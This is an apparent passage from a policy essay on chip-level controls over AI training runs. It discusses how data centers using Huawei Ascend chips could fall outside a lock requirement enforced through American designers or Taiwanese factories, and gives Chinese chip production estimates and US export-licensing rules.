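The developer in A could also look for a data center in B that uses Chinese chips. The American designer and the Taiwanese factory would then have no part in the run, and only A and B could stop it. The US Commerce Department claims some authority over such chips. In May 2025, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors could violate export controls, because their makers had probably used American technology. The warning might deter a company that does business in the United States, but it doesn't enable anyone to switch the chips off.

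Estimates of Chinese production vary. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. If Huawei met that target and each chip did 80% of the useful work of an H100, the year's output would equal 480,000 H100s. That is less than 1% of the roughly 53 million H100-equivalents estimated for the end of 2026, but enough for 16 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

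Most Ascend chips will probably stay in China, where companies can't buy enough advanced American ones. The run in the example would need 50,000 Ascend chips, about a twelfth of the planned output, so a foreign data center might struggle to get that many. That could change as production grows, especially if buyers come to see chips without a foreign lock as safer.

American policy also puts some chip designers beyond the reach of a lock requirement enforced at the factory. According to the National Law Review, the November rule requires a license, whatever the destination, before a factory can supply certain advanced chips to a designer that the United States has neither approved nor authorized. The rule also affects companies outside China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized and need separate approval. A Chinese designer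 that can't use a Taiwanese factory has to rely on one in China, which export controls are meant to make slow and expensive. But a training mandate could then no longer require a lock at the Taiwanese factory, and only China's government could make the designer add one.
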